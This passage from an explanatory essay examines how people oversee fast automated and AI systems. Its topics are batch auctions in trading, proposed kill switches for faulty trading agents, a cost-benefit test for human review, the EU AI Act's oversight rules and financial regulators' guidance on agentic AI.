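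Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price. Orders at the same price in the same batch get equal treatment, whichever arrived first. If one firm is faster than its rivals by δ and each batch lasts τ, its lead matters only for news that arrives in the last δ of a batch, a fraction

δ/τ

of the time. With a lead of ten microseconds and batches of a tenth of a second, that is one part in 10,000. Firms that see the same news must then compete on price. If an outdated offer at £10.01 is for a share now worth £10.03, several firms will want it, and they will bid the price up towards £10.03. The seller gets most of the money that the fastest firm would have taken.

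One objection is that investors would have to send orders without knowing the price they will get, although a limit order caps it. Another is that a firm that buys in one market and hedges in a second takes on risk if the two hold their auctions at different times. Exchanges have also had little reason to try such auctions, since they earn money by selling fast connections and data, as Budish, Robin Lee and Shim argued in a later paper about competition between exchanges.

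Experience with batch auctions is limited. Cboe's European exchange has run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second since 2015, but alongside continuous trading, where traders can still compete on speed. Taiwan matched orders in batches, by the end every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The switch came during the pandemic crash, which makes it hard to compare the market before and after.

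Neither IEX's delay nor a tenth-of-a-second batch gives a person time to think. Even a quick human reaction takes roughly 700 times as long as the delay and more than twice as long as the batch. Delays and batches are worth using because they remove the reward for being first, but a person who wants to question a trade still needs a pause or a limit.

### A stop button for faulty AI

In her June speech on AI agents, Breeden said market simulations could explore whether guardrails are needed to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These guardrails would be similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound further along than it was. Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

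Officials have since set out principles but little detail on how intervention would work. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote in September that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first", before regulation (The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*). He wanted firms to test models before and after deployment, and regulators to learn from near misses (The National, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, 2026). *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) describes his position as a call for a kill switch, though a point of intervention could also be a spending limit or an approval step. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November accepts that agents could leave firms and authorities less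 time to respond and says that the adequacy of system-wide safeguards will need to be assessed, but it sets no threshold and doesn't name who would decide.

The most important choice is which signal triggers the pause. A price trigger works without identifying the cause of a fall, and software can apply it at any speed. Suppose prices fall 2% in a first round of selling, and further rounds follow one a second, each 80% as large as the last. The total fall passes 7% in the sixth round, where an automatic market-wide breaker set at that level would halt trading. If an official took two minutes to decide, prices would already have fallen the full 10%. A market-wide breaker would be new in the UK, because European exchanges generally pause trading in single shares rather than the whole market.

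A trigger designed specifically for faulty AI would have to recognise the fault, and false alarms would be a serious problem. London's stock market is open for about 127,500 minutes a year. If a detector wrongly reported a fault in one of every 10,000 minutes, it would close the market about 13 times a year, while a real fault might occur only once a decade. A person could check each report before trading stopped, but the market would keep falling during the check.

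It is also unclear who could recognise the fault. An exchange sees the orders in its own market but not the reasoning behind them. The company that supplied the model might know that it was faulty without knowing what its customers had bought. The Bank would see more of the system than either, but later. European firms already have to give each trading algorithm a code in their records, which could help an exchange find the orders it wants to stop, but the code does not show whether two firms' algorithms rely on the same model. The November record includes a request for a way to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. That is closer to what is needed, although the request concerns consumers' agents.

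A firm may prefer to shut down its own agents. If many firms do so at once, the market may lose buyers as well as sellers, as happened in 2010 when firms' own safeguards took them out of the market. Some firms will also have half-finished trades. Suppose a firm owns £100 million of shares and has sold the same amount of futures as a hedge. If the shares stop trading and the futures rise by 5%, the firm owes its clearing house £5 million in cash that day. Its shares are probably worth more too, but it can't sell them to pay. Stopping both markets together avoids this mismatch, but it leaves everyone without a way to hedge or a current price for their collateral.

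Payments have to continue even when trading is paused or a system is shut down. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium worried in February that a kill switch might also block payments across the financial system. They also doubted whether kill switches and circuit breakers could keep up with AI agents. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), published on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, had suggested stopping agents by cutting them off from card networks and bank transfers, since they can do little without them. That might suit a shopping agent, but a trading firm cut off this way after a software fault could not pay what it owed its clearing house and would default.

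The Bank is working with firms to identify the minimum activities that must continue or be restored after a severe disruption. It has started with retail and wholesale payments and the settlement of UK government bonds. The work covers any kind of disruption, but the resulting list would also show which activities a kill switch must leave running.

A milder guardrail would let agents place only orders that reduce their positions. Firms could still unwind half-finished trades, and a faulty agent couldn't build up new positions. But if most agents had bought the same shares, the guardrail would let them sell those shares and prevent them from buying more.

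## When is a human check worth its delay, and what does the law require?

Kill switches and trading pauses deal with systems that have already gone wrong. Organisations also have to decide which ordinary actions should wait for a person's approval. They can start by comparing the harm that review prevents with the harm it causes.

Suppose a right action brings a benefit B, a wrong one does harm C, and the system's proposal is wrong with probability p. Without review, the average result is

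(1 − p)B − pC.

A reviewer takes T minutes, catches a share d of the wrong actions and mistakenly blocks a share q of the right ones. Each minute of delay reduces the benefit of a right action by h. With review, the average result is

(1 − p)(1 − q)(B − hT) − p(1 − d)C.

The second result is better than the first if

p·d·C > (1 − p)[q·B + (1 − q)·h·T].

The left side is the harm prevented by catching wrong actions. The right side is the benefit lost by blocking or delaying right ones.

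This comparison uses two invented cases, an earthquake alert and a large money transfer that a bank can reverse only at a cost. In both, 5% of proposed actions are wrong and a correct action is worth 100. The human reviewer takes five minutes, catches 60% of the wrong actions and blocks 2% of the correct ones.

| | Earthquake alert | Large transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong action (C) | 50 | 500 |
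| Harm per minute of delay (h) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Harm prevented by review | 1.5 | 15 |
| Benefit lost through review | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

The figures for the alert understate the loss from human review. A real earthquake alert is worthless after five minutes, so review would destroy its whole benefit, a loss of 95. Even an instant review would fail the test, because it would lose 1.9 by blocking 2% of genuine alerts and save only 1.5 by catching false ones. A program that caught just as many false alerts without noticeable delay would pass the test if it blocked fewer than about 1.6% of genuine ones. For example, it might check whether neighbouring stations had recorded anything, which could have exposed the false alert in Nevada.

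The transfer could wait about 23 hours before review stopped being worthwhile. But d and q get worse as T shrinks. In Lijo's search formula, a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error catches 63% of errors in five minutes and only about 10% in 30 seconds. With a 30-second review, the harm prevented drops to 2.4, only 0.5 more than the 1.9 lost. If haste also raised the share of good transfers blocked from 2% to 3%, the loss would rise to 2.9 and the bank would do better without the check. A bank that measures its reviewers only on quiet days can therefore wrongly conclude that the check is worthwhile on busy days.

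A check may also no longer be worthwhile once the software improves. If the error rate for transfers fell from 5% to 0.5%, review would prevent 1.5 of harm and cost 2.0. This assumes reviewers would still catch the same share of errors, but they would probably catch a smaller share once errors were rarer.

A firm can estimate d by planting errors, and q by reviewing blocked actions a second time without time pressure. The harm C is harder to estimate if one error in a thousand could bankrupt the firm, since a few years of records may contain no such error.

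The test also leaves out reasons for a check that depend little on its average result. Someone refused a loan may be entitled to have a person consider the case, even if this rarely changes the decision. The EU's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on individuals since 2018. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. But a right to human consideration need not delay every action. A lender can hear an appeal after a refusal, and a dispatcher can send the ambulance before anyone examines how the software ranked the call.

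### Deciding in advance

People can pre-authorise an action instead of approving it each time. They agree on the trigger and the response beforehand, when they have time to argue about both.

Humanitarian agencies use this method to release money before a disaster. In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh triggered a plan that UN agencies had already agreed on. A forecast about ten days ahead started the preparations, and a second one, about five days ahead, released the aid. The UN's emergency fund provided $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. They compared these households with similar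 ones that did not get the payment, so the result is better evidence that cash helps in a flood than that sending it early does.

Officials who choose such a trigger have to accept that some payments will not be followed by a flood. Suppose a payment costs 50 and prevents losses of 125 if the flood comes. It is worth making whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 40%, so at that threshold six payments in ten would turn out to be unnecessary. Those payments are easier to defend if everyone agreed to the odds beforehand.

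A badly designed trigger can also block help that people can see is needed. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose payouts depend on a computer model of rainfall and crops. In 2016 about 6.7 million Malawians needed food aid, but the model calculated that no payout was due because it was based on a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. After an investigation, the insurer agreed in November to pay about $8 million, about seven months after the government had declared a disaster. Pre-authorisation gives people months to look for such mistakes, but they still need a quick way to act when the trigger fails.

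Limits on size also make sense once the test includes the reviewer's wages. If five minutes of review costs 5 in the same units as before, checking the large transfer is still worthwhile because it gains 13. For a transfer a tenth as large, with benefits and harms reduced in proportion, checking gains only 1.3 and still costs 5. The bank should therefore start reviewing transfers at a little under two fifths of the original size. Like a broker, the bank also needs a limit on the total value of transfers.

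Software can also take a mild first step and leave the drastic one to a person. Designers of many nuclear plants follow a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must keep the reactor safe for the first half hour without operators' help. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have been able to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. In both cases, the automatic step creates time for human judgement. But holding a payment can still do harm, for example if a family loses a house because the deposit arrived late, so the first step has to pass the test too.

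Finally, people can review actions afterwards, which causes no delay. This is worthwhile if p·d·r·C exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time, where r is the share of the harm that people can still undo. That share is close to 1 for a mistaken card payment that the bank can refund and close to 0 for an unnecessary evacuation, although a later review may still improve the next decision.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

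The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

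Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule. For other high-risk systems, it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The article sets no minimum time for intervening, so a supplier could provide a working stop button that nobody could press in time, though it would be hard to call that effective oversight.

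The list of high-risk uses on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance. It also includes AI that classifies emergency calls or decides which crews to send first, because those decisions affect people's lives and health. A model like Copenhagen's, which flagged suspected cardiac arrests, would probably count as high-risk. Borderline cases, such as software that only transcribes calls, may depend on the Commission's guidance. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes a section on emergency calls and dispatch.

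Trading systems are not on the list. They fall under financial rules such as RTS 6, which apply whether or not a program uses AI. Article 14 therefore applies to a model that ranks ambulance calls but not to one that sells a billion euros of shares. The rules differ because the Act mainly protects people's safety and rights, while financial law mainly protects orderly markets. Neither set of rules requires a person to approve each decision.

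Two other gaps matter more for emergency managers. The entry on the Act's high-risk list covers calls and dispatch but does not mention public warnings, so a machine-learned flood forecast would not clearly be high-risk unless an agency used it to send out crews. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European program that worked like EPIC, which issues earthquake alerts in seconds, would probably not count as AI.

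None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including emergency dispatch and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
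| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public call centre that installs a dispatch system in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. A private lender might never have to bring its old credit-scoring model into compliance. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), gives the earlier start date of 2026, but its advice that call centres will need to review their practices still applies.

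### Guidance for banks

Financial regulators have published more specific advice, most of it voluntary. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft recommends human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as decisions on health insurance claims. For agents that carry out financial transactions, it suggests requiring approval by one person, or authorisation by two, for transactions above a certain value. It also advises firms to investigate reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends, and to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

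According to the draft, oversight is meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. That list doesn't mention time, which may be part of ability. But a firm could train its reviewers well, give them full authority and still leave them too little time by sending them 500 cases a day.

The board published its final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and that higher-risk uses need more intensive oversight. The board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason as people do. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools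 or prompts. The value of p in the test can therefore change with any upgrade, so a bank would have to reconsider its approval limits after each one.

The main US guidance on the risks of banks' models, which dates from 2011, calls for people independent of a model's developers to challenge its assumptions and check its results. According to the guidance, they need the incentives, competence and influence to do so. This oversight covers the model as a whole and doesn't require anyone to approve individual outputs.

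Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* reports that US regulators have since amended this guidance so that it "does not apply to generative or agentic AI". It would still cover a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not a language-model agent doing the same job. Banks are still responsible for their agents, but for now they have less specific guidance on them than on conventional models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies involved, still wants human oversight built into banks' work, and the agencies are preparing to ask for views on how to manage the risks of these newer systems.

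### Can people do the oversight that rules assume?

Many of the firms Breeden regulates share her doubt that a person can approve everything an agent does. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that firms told the Bank of England in February that their usual methods of control were under strain. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the firms wanted to move towards testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in lighter checks, but they are right that an agent can easily take more actions than people have time to review.

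*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, describes five roles for people working with AI: operating it as a tool, collaborating with it, asking it for recommendations, approving its actions, and observing while it acts within agreed limits. Mills expects many firms to move towards the observing role by 2030, but few parts of finance to become fully autonomous. No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change the UK's rule that named senior managers are accountable for what happens in their area. A manager can fairly be held accountable for a badly chosen limit, but it is less clear what it means to hold them responsible for one odd decision, among millions, that nobody saw.

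Shaping Tomorrow goes too far in interpreting all this as regulators conceding that human oversight cannot keep up with agents, since the Financial Stability Board, in its final text, asks for more human approval in risky cases. The two positions are compatible if firms require approval less often and choose the cases better. Some regulators are also experimenting with AI that checks other AI. Such checks could make T almost zero, but a checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors, in which case d would be low for the errors it is meant to catch.

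Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. In his view, the policies then make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems and a person to blame when the systems fail. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

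Green's argument can hold even if reviewers catch most errors. Suppose an agency would use an unsupervised system only if it was wrong at most 1% of the time, but accepts one that is wrong 5% of the time because a person will check it. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 2% of all decisions will still be wrong, twice the rate the agency would have accepted without a reviewer. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence beyond the policies themselves. If an agency would have used the same system anyway, adding a reviewer is a clear improvement.

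The AI Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this requirement because it puts the duty mainly on suppliers, neglects how design and working conditions cause overreliance, and is hard to enforce. The criticism is persuasive, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* left most hidden errors unfixed even though they knew the automatic checks were limited. A supplier can add an on-screen warning, but the call centre that buys the system decides how many calls each dispatcher handles.

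A defender of the Act could reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a system that people cannot oversee would break the law. That would answer much of Green's criticism, provided regulators asked for evidence. Green similarly proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that research supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit the case for public review. To gather this evidence for a dispatch system, an agency could simulate calls at the rate of a busy night and plant errors in the software's output. If dispatchers caught few of those errors, the agency would have to hire more people, give the software less authority or do without it.
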